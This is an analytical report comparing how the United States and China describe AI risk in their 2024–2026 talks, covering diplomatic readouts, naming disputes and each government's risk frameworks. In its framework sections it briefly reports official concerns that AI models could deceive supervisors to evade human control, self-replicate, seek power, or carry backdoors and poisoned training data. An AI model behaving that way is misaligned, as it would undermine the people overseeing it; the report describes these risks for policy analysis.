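# How the United States and China Define AI Risk Differently in Their Talks

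## The two governments and the meetings where they discuss AI

The United States and China have the world's two leading AI industries, and their governments have discussed AI's dangers on and off since 2024. Officials first met in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden. No second round followed after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, revived the idea of talks in Beijing in May 2026. In September 2026 they set up a standing dialogue and agreed to open a channel for the two governments to alert each other to serious AI incidents.

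Outsiders know these talks mainly through what each government chooses to publish, and the two governments publish separately.

### Readouts, agendas and framings

A readout is one government's published summary of a diplomatic meeting. The other side does not approve it, whereas both sides negotiate the wording of a joint statement. This makes a readout good evidence of what a government wants people to think about a meeting, but weaker evidence of what happened there. The same is true of White House fact sheets listing results and of reports by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Omissions are especially easy to misread. A government may leave a topic out because nobody raised it, or because the other side raised it and the government preferred not to mention it.

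The United States and China gave very different accounts of their May 2026 summit in Beijing. Fox News (2026) reported that the American readout left out Taiwan, while the Chinese one centred on it. Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) noted that the White House announced agreement on the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes, but Chinese statements did not affirm agreement on either.

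Trump and Xi touched on technology only lightly at their summit, and neither government's readout explicitly mentioned the technology rivalry, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies' *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. The readouts also omitted the summit's main result on AI, an agreement to hold government talks on the subject. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed the agreement four days after Trump left, in response to a reporter's question, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

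In May 2026, the United States and China both wanted to discuss safeguards for AI, but they differed in how they described the problem and who causes it. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told CNBC that the aim was a protocol to keep powerful models out of the hands of "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. In his view, Washington could have the conversation because it was ahead. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), an analysis by three researchers at the university's AI governance centre in Shanghai, collects these remarks and interprets them as an attempt to focus the talks on a shared outside threat rather than on anything the two states might do to each other. On the Chinese side, Guo did not blame anyone or say that either country was ahead. He spoke of two leading AI powers that need to promote the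 technology's development and improve its governance for everyone's benefit.

The two governments use different names for their dialogue. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, because the Trump administration has preferred "super intelligence", or SI, as its name for AI in general since September 2026. Elsewhere the term usually means systems that surpass human ability. The White House said the two leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese ministry's list does not use it.

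Some technical terms recur in both governments' texts. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Misuse is harm done by people or states who use an AI system for a bad purpose, such as when a criminal gang uses a model to attack a bank's computers. It does not include harm caused by the system's own failure.

Export controls are laws that forbid the sale of listed goods and technology abroad or require a licence for it. The United States has barred sales of Nvidia's high-end AI chips to China since October 2022 (Asia Times, 2026), though it has recently loosened the ban in places. Around the time of the Beijing summit, the US Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200 chips each, according to a Reuters report cited by the Fudan researchers. The H200 is less advanced than Nvidia's best chips. Nvidia had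 delivered none by late May. China has its own export controls, most importantly on rare earths, metals used in magnets for cars and many other machines.

### The meetings

- Woodside, California, November 2023. Biden and Xi agreed to start government talks on AI. Chinese texts usually call this the San Francisco summit.
- Geneva, 14 May 2024. Officials held the first round of those talks, on the technology's risks and its global governance.
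- Lima, November 2024. Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- Beijing, 13–15 May 2026. Trump and Xi agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI.
- New York, 20 September 2026. Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng discussed AI during a round of trade talks.
- Washington, 23–25 September 2026. Trump and Xi established the dialogue and agreed to create the incident channel.
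- Shenzhen, 19 November 2026. Trump and Xi met for an hour beside the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), and Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks.

The list has an eighteen-month gap. Trump and Xi met in the South Korean city of Busan at the end of October 2025, but the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) presents the outcome as a trade bargain in which China would act on the chemicals used to make fentanyl, end its controls on rare earths, and stop retaliating against American chipmakers. AI came up only briefly, when Xi, according to the Chinese readout, named it among several fields with good prospects for cooperation, alongside money laundering and infectious disease. No AI talks followed that year. Fudan University's researchers write that the second round of the Geneva dialogue never reached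 the agenda once the new administration took office.

Outside specialists mostly credit one frontier model with ending the lull. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic gave a limited group of users access to Mythos, a model with formidable abilities in cyberattack and defence. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of experts on Chinese technology policy, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute argues that the release shifted discussion of AI risk from pleasant abstractions to specific vulnerabilities. Beijing at first suspected hype or a pretext for shutting China out. By Lee's account, it then came to worry that American firms would build such tools, withhold them from China, and leave Chinese telecom networks and logistics exposed. The explanation is plausible and the timing fits, even if neither government shares it.

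It is less clear what happened to the dialogue after September. The Chinese foreign ministry's list put the next exchange in November 2026, while the White House said "by November" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release (prepared remarks, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) includes a sentence from Xi on AI but does not mention a session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether officials held one that month. The presidents expect to meet again in December, at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

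### Who speaks for each side

In 2024 both governments treated AI as a matter for diplomats and security officials. The State Department and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy, spoke for the United States, and the foreign ministry spoke for China.

By 2026 the Treasury had taken over the American lead. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that Bessent headed the US delegation in New York, which included the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, and that He Lifeng led for China. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* had named the same three men in May 2025 as the leads for trade negotiations, which were then about tariffs. China's commerce ministry, which handles trade policy and much of the country's export control, now briefs the press on the talks.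 The foreign ministry is still involved, and it announced the May agreement and published the list of results from Washington.

The Fudan researchers partly attribute Bessent's role to a vacancy. David Sacks, who had run AI policy at the White House, left that post in March 2026 for an advisory council, and the two trade teams were already discussing AI before the Beijing summit. On that reading, Bessent took on AI because he already had a counterpart and a schedule of meetings, and nobody needed a separate reason for a finance minister to negotiate about it.

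### An AI dialogue inside the trade talks

On 24 September 2026 a commerce ministry spokesman, He Yadong, announced that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", at that mechanism's eighth round. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) carried the statement. The two governments had already met on AI in Geneva more than two years before, but New York was the first AI dialogue in the trade channel and the first under Trump. When the leaders referred to the "next" exchange in their announcement days later, they seem to have counted from New York and left out Geneva.

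What the two governments can trade depends partly on where they discuss AI. At the New York talks, the same officials dealt with a tariff truce due to expire on 10 November, American complaints about the supply of rare-earth magnets, and AI (*US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit*, 2026). Diplomats in Geneva had no tariff concessions to offer. Negotiators who handle all these issues together can, in principle, offer concessions on goods or chips in return for concessions on AI safety. Beijing has more reason to like this arrangement than Washington does, since it regards American chip controls as both an economic and an AI grievance, and the trade talks are a natural place to raise it.

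Such an exchange is so far only a possibility, and the Chinese list of results from Washington does not include one. It is hard to establish even whether the two sides discussed chips in May. Greer called the controls "not a major topic of discussion", and Trump, within a single conversation with reporters, first denied that the subject had come up and then said it had. The American negotiators are also limited in what they can concede, because the Commerce Department, not the Treasury, issues chip licences.

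The arrangement also ties the AI talks to the state of the trade relationship. The governments have extended their trade truce only to 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). If the truce collapses, the officials who discuss AI would lose their regular occasion to meet. However, the separate AI dialogue met only once and lapsed with a change of president, while the trade channel had reached its eighth round by September 2026. The AI talks may last longer in a channel that both governments need for other reasons.

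An economic ministry also notices some risks more readily than others. Analysts whom the Fudan researchers cite say one American worry is that criminals or terrorists could use AI to attack the global financial system, a natural concern for a Treasury Secretary. No one in a delegation of trade officials is obviously responsible for military AI. The Chinese list places a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces outside its numbered items, separately from the AI dialogue.

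In the DigiChina forum, Cory Combs of the consultancy Trivium China makes a related point about a planned Board of Investment that Bessent is to chair. He argues that whether a borderline technology counts as "sensitive" depends on who runs the process, and that the Treasury puts national security first but is slower than other agencies to dismiss the economic benefits of dealing with China. Combs was writing about factories and batteries, but his reasoning applies fairly well to AI, though there are no AI examples yet.

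This arrangement could change. The September list numbers the trade mechanism and the AI dialogue separately, which is consistent with AI becoming a separate track. But in November it was still Bessent who described the dialogue.

### The usual contrast

Accounts of the talks commonly describe Washington as wanting to discuss misuse, military AI and the safety of frontier models. They describe Beijing as wanting respect for each state's sovereignty over AI, recognition of a right to develop the technology, an end to what it regards as the deliberate withholding of chips and know-how, and a leading role for the United Nations. Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong whom Asia Times quoted in July 2026, gave a partisan version. He predicted that the September talks would yield "a handful of toothless risk management clauses" because the United States would not compromise on access to technology and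 looser export controls, which he considered the things China truly cares about.

Considerable evidence supports this contrast, but the November meetings don't fit it well. *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that in Shenzhen Xi asked the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, while Trump said he opposed global regulation of AI. Nine days earlier, Bessent had also spoken of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The contrast may describe the Biden years better than the present, or the two governments' public language better than their aims. Each part of it still needs to be checked against what the two governments have written and done.

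## What each government says was discussed

Both American and Chinese accounts are available for four of the meetings: Geneva in May 2024, then Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen in 2026. The accounts sometimes differ in type. For Geneva, the American account is a statement by a White House spokesperson, and the Chinese account is a social media post by a department of the foreign ministry. For Shenzhen, the fullest American account is a television interview with Scott Bessent. Only the Washington summit produced two lists of results that allow a line-by-line comparison.

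### Geneva, May 2024: two complaints

The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) says in one sentence that the two delegations exchanged perspectives on "AI safety and risk management". The rest of its account of the discussion gives American positions. The United States spoke of AI's value for sustainable development in rich and poor countries, and of the need for systems that are "safe, secure, and trustworthy". It "raised concerns over the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China), and wanted open lines of communication as part of "responsibly managing competition".

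According to the Star Tribune's *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, Watson did not explain what kind of misuse she meant or who else was misusing AI. She could have meant surveillance, hacking or propaganda, and her statement gives no clue which.

The Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs at China's foreign ministry published the Chinese account on WeChat. An English version, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), appeared on the Chinese government's website. According to this version, the two sides discussed the risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of concern". China wanted the United Nations to be the "main channel" for governing AI worldwide, and stated its "solemn position" on American "restrictions and repression" against China in AI. The text does not list these restrictions, but the most important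 by then were the export controls on chips.

Washington accused China of misusing AI, Beijing accused the United States of trying to stop China from having it, and neither government's account mentioned the other's complaint. Beijing also reported that both sides saw opportunities as well as risks in AI and would carry out what their presidents had agreed in San Francisco. Watson reported no joint conclusion. Geopolitechs, a website on technology and geopolitics that translated the whole Chinese post, judged that the two sides agreed on very little and that the meeting had no material outcome.

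Two details fit poorly with the usual contrast between the agendas. The American statement mentioned developing countries, while the Chinese one referred only to AI's role in economic and social development generally. And neither account mentions military AI, supposedly an American priority, perhaps because neither government listed its defence ministry among the participants. The American delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, so the Chinese complaint about restrictions reached the relevant officials. The Chinese delegation came from the foreign ministry, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office, and the bodies that run science, industry, economic planning and the internet.

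### Beijing, May 2026: the two meanings of "strategic stability"

Two years later, the accounts shared a phrase. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May said Trump and Xi wanted a "constructive relationship of strategic stability on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". The phrase came from Beijing, whose officials had used it prominently during the visit, and Arms Control Today described the White House as echoing them.

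In arms control, strategic stability usually means a nuclear balance in which neither side could gain by striking first. American officials also use the phrase more loosely for efforts to lower the risk of conflict between rivals. The fact sheet does not define the phrase, and the text after it mostly covers commerce: aircraft, soybeans, beef, and two new boards for trade and investment, which the White House called the "cornerstone" of the agreement.

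China gives the phrase a wider meaning and attaches more conditions to it. Xi described a relationship based mainly on cooperation, with measured competition and "a normal stability in which differences are controllable", as quoted in Daily Sabah's *US reaction subdued after China lauds 'new positioning' in ties*. He expected it to guide relations for three years and beyond, which covers the rest of Trump's term. *China and the U.S. Agreed to ‘Strategic Stability’ in Beijing*, Zongyuan Zoe Liu's comparison of the two readouts for the Council on Foreign Relations, lists the conditions that the foreign minister, Wang Yi, then set out: competition within "proper limits", respect for China's "core interests", and acceptance of each country's political system and path of development. Taiwan is the most important of those interests. In Liu's reading, Beijing also wants the United States to stop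 defining the relationship mainly as strategic competition.

American language on competition had already changed. The Biden White House had justified the Geneva talks as a way to manage competition, but the word does not appear in Trump's fact sheet.

On the American understanding, two rivals can warn each other about dangerous AI accidents while each tries to stay ahead, so a hotline and a new export control are compatible. On the Chinese understanding, a new control might violate the agreement by pushing competition past its proper limits. Soon after the summit, The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, wrote in *Washington and Beijing Produce Divergent Readouts on Trump-Xi Summit* that it was unclear whether the United States had in effect promised to continue its freeze on competitive measures, including new export controls.

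The US government's later conduct suggests that it had made no such promise, or did not believe it had. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting in November, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Xi still used the phrase in Shenzhen. He may have decided that the framework mattered more to him than a public quarrel over one breach.

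Beijing did get the word "respect" added to the American text. In May the White House spoke of "fairness and reciprocity". By September both governments were writing "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) shows this wording in the American text. Respect for core interests and for China's political system was central to Wang's explanation, and in November Xi said that he and Trump had given the relationship "new meaning" on this basis, according to Xinhua. The addition looks trivial in English, and American officials probably regarded it as a courtesy.

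The May fact sheet doesn't mention the planned AI talks, which is odd because it is otherwise so detailed. It lists yttrium and scandium among the scarce minerals China was to supply, and gives the number of American beef plants that would regain access to the Chinese market. It also has a section on newly created institutions, where an AI dialogue would have fitted. On the American side, Trump and Bessent confirmed the talks informally, as Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* recounts. The fact sheet may have left the talks out because it was meant for the American workers, farmers and industry named in its title, and talks with China about AI offered them no obvious benefit.

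### Washington, September 2026: "SI" and "AI"

After the Washington summit, the two governments described their AI agreement in nearly identical sentences. The White House wrote that they had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used the same words in its list of eight results, but with "AI" in place of "SI". Both texts then give the date of the next exchange and end with "a bilateral communication channel", for "SI incidents" in the American text and "AI incidents" in the Chinese one.

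The two governments' accounts contain the same three sentences in the same order, so officials must have agreed the passage in advance, even though neither side presented it as a joint statement. Xi also spoke of exchanging views on AI's "risks and benefits" when he met Trump on 24 September, which suggests that the wording was ready before the leaders met.

The passage was easy to agree on partly because it contains so little. It names no particular risk, does not use the words "safety", "misuse" or "military", and does not mention chips or the United Nations. Neither text explains what would count as an incident, which Berkowitz noticed at once. The Chinese ministry did not give AI much prominence either, listing it seventh, between cooperation against drug trafficking and the arrival of two pandas at the Atlanta zoo.

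Translation can widen the small gap between "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one. *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, rendered the American wording as "before November".

#### The dispute over the name

Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound "fake". He called "super intelligence" a "much more accurate" term and said that all American documents would use it. He had used the term in a speech to the United Nations earlier in September, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The fact sheet presented the name as the choice of both leaders.

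The Chinese ministry kept the old name, almost certainly on purpose. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the state visit went online late on 25 September, Washington time, and the English version of the Chinese list is timestamped about seven hours later. When reporters asked about the discrepancy that same day, a foreign ministry spokesperson replied that China attached importance to the American position and "respects their choice of the term", according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The spokesperson added that the parties could talk further "to seek consensus" as the technology developed.

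This answer does not contradict the White House directly, but it treats the term as America's choice, not a shared one. Its mention of seeking consensus also suggests that the two governments had not yet settled the matter. Both accounts could still be honest. If Xi politely told Trump that the United States was free to use whatever name it liked, the White House could have taken as agreement what Beijing considered only courtesy. Two days later another spokesman, Guo Jiakun, spoke of the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", close to the name that China had used for the Geneva talks.

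The dispute matters mainly to people who have to interpret these texts. The new name, "super intelligence" (SI), covers all AI, so a channel for "SI incidents" includes accidents with less capable models. Readers who take the term in its usual sense would think the channel excludes those accidents, and wrongly conclude that the Chinese text covers far more than the American one. The mistake is especially easy to make in Chinese, where the literal translation of the new term also suggests something beyond ordinary AI.

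#### What each side added on its own

China also published its own account of the leaders' conversation on 24 September, and it contains much more than the agreed passage. According to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reason to cooperate. He said they should use their respective strengths "rather than guarding against each other", work together against "misuse and abuse", and keep the technology under human control.

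In Geneva, Washington had used the word "misuse" in an accusation against China. Xi now used it for a problem that the two countries could tackle together. China's earlier complaint of "repression" seems to have survived in a milder form, since "guarding against each other" probably refers to American restrictions on technology.

In Sputnik's report, Trump answered that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should maintain their dialogue and strengthen cooperation. The Chinese text uses the standard word for artificial intelligence, but a translator could easily have chosen that word, so we can't tell from it which term Trump used in the room.

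In the following days, officials on both sides returned to matters the agreed passage had left out. On 28 September Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" and said that the UN should have a central role in governing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. Bessent suggested that future sessions could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors, neither of which is on the Chinese list.

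### Shenzhen, November 2026: human control of what?

The accounts of Shenzhen are the most similar in substance but the hardest to compare. In Xinhua's readout, Xi called on the two countries to strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI's "safety risks", and make sure that AI "always remains under human control". The readout presents these as Xi's proposals, not as points of agreement, and it attributes no remark on AI to Trump. It does describe a plan to put strategic stability into practice as agreed.

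The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He counted this among the main achievements of the trip.

In both accounts, humans stay in charge, but Xi spoke about AI in general and did not mention weapons or armed forces, while Bessent spoke only about military decisions. Bessent's wording shifted during the interview from "any" military decisions to "major military actions", which would exclude smaller actions. The Chinese text has no equivalent of either version.

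The accounts may differ because the presidents discussed military AI and Beijing preferred not to publish the fact, or because Xi made his general remark and Bessent understood it in military terms. Trump's opening remarks, as Ng reported them, don't settle the question because they dealt with Iran, shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, trade and farmers.

In his television interview, Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using in cyberattacks. The United States had made a similar accusation in its official statement in 2024, but in 2026 it came from Bessent in an interview in which he also praised an agreement with China.

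### The four pairs compared

The table covers AI and, for Beijing, the general terms of the relationship. The Washington row includes China's separate account of the leaders' talks.

| Meeting | In both accounts | Only in the American account | Only in the Chinese account | Same thing, different name or meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | An exchange on AI's risks and each country's approach to them | Misuse, "including by the PRC"; "safe, secure, and trustworthy" systems; managing competition | American "restrictions and repression"; the UN as "main channel" | The 2023 summit is "Woodside" for Washington and "San Francisco" for Beijing |
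| Beijing, May 2026 | "Strategic stability"; boards for trade and investment | Rare earths; North Korea's nuclear programme | Taiwan; Ukraine; the AI dialogue, in a spokesman's answer on 19 May | "Strategic stability" means lower risk and steady trade for Washington, and limits on competition for Beijing |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on "risks and benefits"; a channel for incidents | An agreement by both leaders to use the name "super intelligence" | Xi's appeal to prevent misuse, keep human control and stop "guarding against each other" | "SI" for Washington, "AI" for Beijing |
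| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should stay in control | An agreement on human involvement in military decisions | "Safety risks" of AI; closer coordination against them | "SI" for Bessent, "AI" for Xi |

### How far to trust the readouts

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, observed that American and Chinese readouts can seem to describe two different meetings because each government concentrates on what matters to its constituencies at home. Some of the differences in the table may therefore reflect different audiences more than different negotiating positions.

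The American account in May did not mention Taiwan, but WNYC's *China's leader warns Trump* reported Xi's warning to Trump that mishandling the issue could lead to "clashes and even conflicts". Trump also told reporters on the flight home that Xi had raised American arms sales to the island. So the absence of military AI from both Geneva accounts, and of chips from the September texts, does not prove that those topics went unmentioned.

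Positive claims also vary in reliability. A government knows what it complained about, so Watson's sentence on misuse and the Chinese sentence on restrictions are solid evidence of what each side wanted on the record. A government's account of what the other side accepted is much less reliable. The White House's announcement about "super intelligence" was such a claim, and within a day Beijing declined to confirm it. Bessent's report on military decisions is another, and it deserves some caution until a Chinese official repeats it. The September passage on the dialogue is the best evidence in the set, because both governments published it in almost the same form.

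Translation is a lesser problem, but it can change the tone. The official English version of the Geneva post uses the harsher word "repression" for American restrictions, which Geopolitechs translates as "pressure". The official version also calls the UN the "main channel", while Geopolitechs gives it a "leading role". The official English is the better guide to what Beijing wanted foreigners to read.

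## What each government counts as an AI risk

The documents each government writes for its own companies and regulators are a better guide to what it counts as a danger than readouts, which contain a few words that officials chose for an outside audience. China has a single official list, which a standards committee has revised every September since 2024. The United States has no such list, so readers have to piece its categories together from executive orders, speeches and the duties of a small testing centre. Two presidents have disagreed about what those categories should include.

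### The American categories under Biden

The most exact American definition is in Executive Order 14110 on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, which Biden signed in October 2023. Its strictest rules applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that could seriously endanger national security, the economy or public health. For example, such a model could help people without expertise make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, make powerful cyberattacks easier by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, or evade human control by deceiving its supervisors.

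Weapons and cyberattacks are cases of misuse, but deception is a failure of the model itself and could happen even if every user meant well. The definition covers misuse by both criminal gangs and hostile governments.

Biden's order required companies to report safety test results to the Commerce Department if they trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold that no known model had then reached. The department also set up an AI Safety Institute to develop better tests. Other parts of the order covered discrimination, workers' rights and labels for AI-generated content. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox* describes the order as part of an attempt to restore some of the Obama administration's ethics commitments, but argues that countering China remained the foundation of Biden's AI policy.

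### The turn away from "safety"

Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States declined to sign the summit's declaration, which China signed. In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

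The Trump administration largely dropped discrimination and other social harms from the federal AI agenda. Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue, of Tongji University in Shanghai, call this change "de-ethicisation" in *特朗普2.0时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* (2025). They see national security as the core of Trump's AI policy, combined with a preference for innovation and minimal regulation.

US officials still counted security threats as AI risks. Lutnick told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to look for hidden backdoors and foreign influence in the AI systems of American adversaries. Vance's speech in Paris also accused authoritarian governments of using AI for surveillance and propaganda. Loss of control was in a weaker position, because an official who wants risks to be demonstrable will probably pay little attention to a danger that nobody has yet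 observed.

By 2026 such dangers were easier to observe. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Lawfare's title calls the system "de facto" because on 12 June the Commerce Department nevertheless used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company could not restore until 1 July.

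Biden had asked companies for test results, whereas Trump's order asks for the model itself before the public can use it. This is more intrusive than Biden's oversight, at least for companies that take part, even though the Trump administration rejected "safety". Its reasons for oversight are narrower than Biden's and have little to do with fairness or jobs.

### China's framework

China lists AI risks in its *AI Safety Governance Framework*, published by TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. TC260 works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Version 1.0 of the framework (2024) divided risks into two groups.

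Inherent risks come from the technology. They include systems whose reasoning nobody can explain, biased or invented answers, training data that an attacker has tampered with, and backdoors in software tools. Application risks, the more political group, arise when people put AI to use. One entry concerns AI-generated content that threatens citizens' lives and property, national security and "ideological security", which in China means the Communist Party's hold over political ideas. Another covers "cognitive warfare", the use of AI to spread false news, interfere in another country's affairs or shape the public's values.

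Version 2.0, published in September 2025, added a third group, "derivative" risks, for the effects of widespread AI use on society and the environment. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, by a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists lost jobs, pressure on energy and other resources, and threats to education among them. Version 2.0 also graded risks on five levels, from low to "extremely serious", according to where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. The 2024 version has only two groups, although Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* attributes all three to it. In that version, TC260 put social upheaval and loss of control under the ethics of applications.

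Some of the social risks China lists have no American counterpart. According to *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), version 2.0 of China's framework warns that AI is upsetting conventional views on employment, childbirth and education, and so challenging "the traditional social order". An American official might worry about AI's effect on jobs, but would be unlikely to treat changing attitudes to childbirth as an AI safety issue.

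Other entries would be familiar to US officials. TC260 warned in 2025 that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also said that AI might suddenly become much more intelligent, copy itself, seek power and compete with humanity for control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) notes that the proposed safeguards include "circuit breakers" and one-click controls for extreme situations.

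TC260's *人工智能安全治理框架3.0* (2026), published ten days before Xi and Trump met in Washington, keeps the three groups and adds an appendix on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. According to the preface, AI has begun to show signs of improving itself at an accelerating rate, and people need to watch whether its speed and direction will become impossible for humans to predict and control. In a state television interview, reprinted as Huaqiao Net's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Beijing law professor Wen Yuheng explained the interest in agents by saying that what they do online can now affect the physical world.

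It is hard to infer China's priorities from the framework's long list of risks. Sheehan and Singer count nearly thirty in version 2.0 and note that the framework is not binding. Controlling politically sensitive content has been the main motive for China's binding AI rules for companies, and Sheehan and Singer don't expect this to change. The framework still has some force. Wen called it a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company, and TC260 began turning version 1.0 into technical standards within four months.

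The Chinese list may also be broad because of how China plans to use AI. In the Brookings podcast discussion *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026), Kyle Chan argued that American companies concentrate on building artificial general intelligence, which could do any mental task a human can, while China mainly wants to use AI in its factories, hospitals and schools. A government that plans to use AI so widely has good reason to think about employment and education. Chan's contrast fits Chinese companies better than Chinese regulators, who by 2026 were also writing about self-improving AI.

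### Anquan: one word for safety and security

In English, safety usually means protection from accidents and unintended harm, and security means protection from attackers or threats to the state. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both, so either word is a correct translation in the title of TC260's framework. TC260's official translation uses "Safety", while *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (Mark, 2024), a note for a law firm's clients, uses "Security".

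Even the official English text switches between "safety" and "security". Most headings mention "safety risks", but one has "safety and security risks", and the opening principles give equal weight to "development and security". *Anquan* is also the word translated as "security" in the "cybersecurity" of the committee's name.

Translating *anquan* as either "safety" or "security" can mislead. Readers expecting a safety document will be surprised to find ideology and export restrictions in it, and may suspect the drafters of hiding politics in a technical text, while readers expecting a security document will wonder why it covers biased answers. The list of risks is more coherent in Chinese, since a software fault, a hacker, a rumour and an embargo can all threaten *anquan*.

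The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so translation can change how a leader's position comes across. In Paris, Vance rejected the word "safety" while his government kept working on national security. If his remark were translated with *anquan*, he would seem to have no interest in either. In Xinhua's English report of the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Xi warned of AI's "safety risks". If he used the ordinary Chinese term, the translators could equally have written "security risks". "Safety" makes him sound closer to Western researchers who worry about losing control of AI, while "security" would make him sound more like a head of state worried about his enemies.

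### Misuse by whom?

"Misuse" can refer to actions by people or states, so the term doesn't specify who is to blame. In Geneva, the United States complained about misuse by the Chinese state. In May 2026, Bessent spoke instead of "non-state actors", though the definition had not changed.

A joint promise to "prevent misuse" could refer to misuse by criminals or by states. Preventing criminal misuse is a fairly small commitment, since each government has to watch its own companies and share warnings. Preventing misuse by states is a larger one, because each would have to restrain its own hackers, propagandists and armed forces, and let the other side check.

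TC260's 2024 text attributes risks to "misuse, abuse, and malicious use", which suggests that misuse need not be malicious. One entry concerns office staff who type confidential information into a chatbot through "improper usage". An American negotiator may therefore take "misuse" to mean terrorism, while a Chinese counterpart may also mean carelessness by office staff. The Chinese list implicitly covers states too, because it includes interference in other countries' internal affairs, which is mostly done by governments. TC260 names no country, but its officials probably have the United States in mind.

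After the Washington summit, Wang Yi told reporters that the two presidents had agreed to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). He did not say whose misuse he meant, and either president could have agreed to this without admitting that his own government had misused AI.

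### Four test cases

The categories are easier to compare when applied to particular events. Neither government has ruled on these exact four cases, so some of what follows is inferred from each government's documents and past statements.

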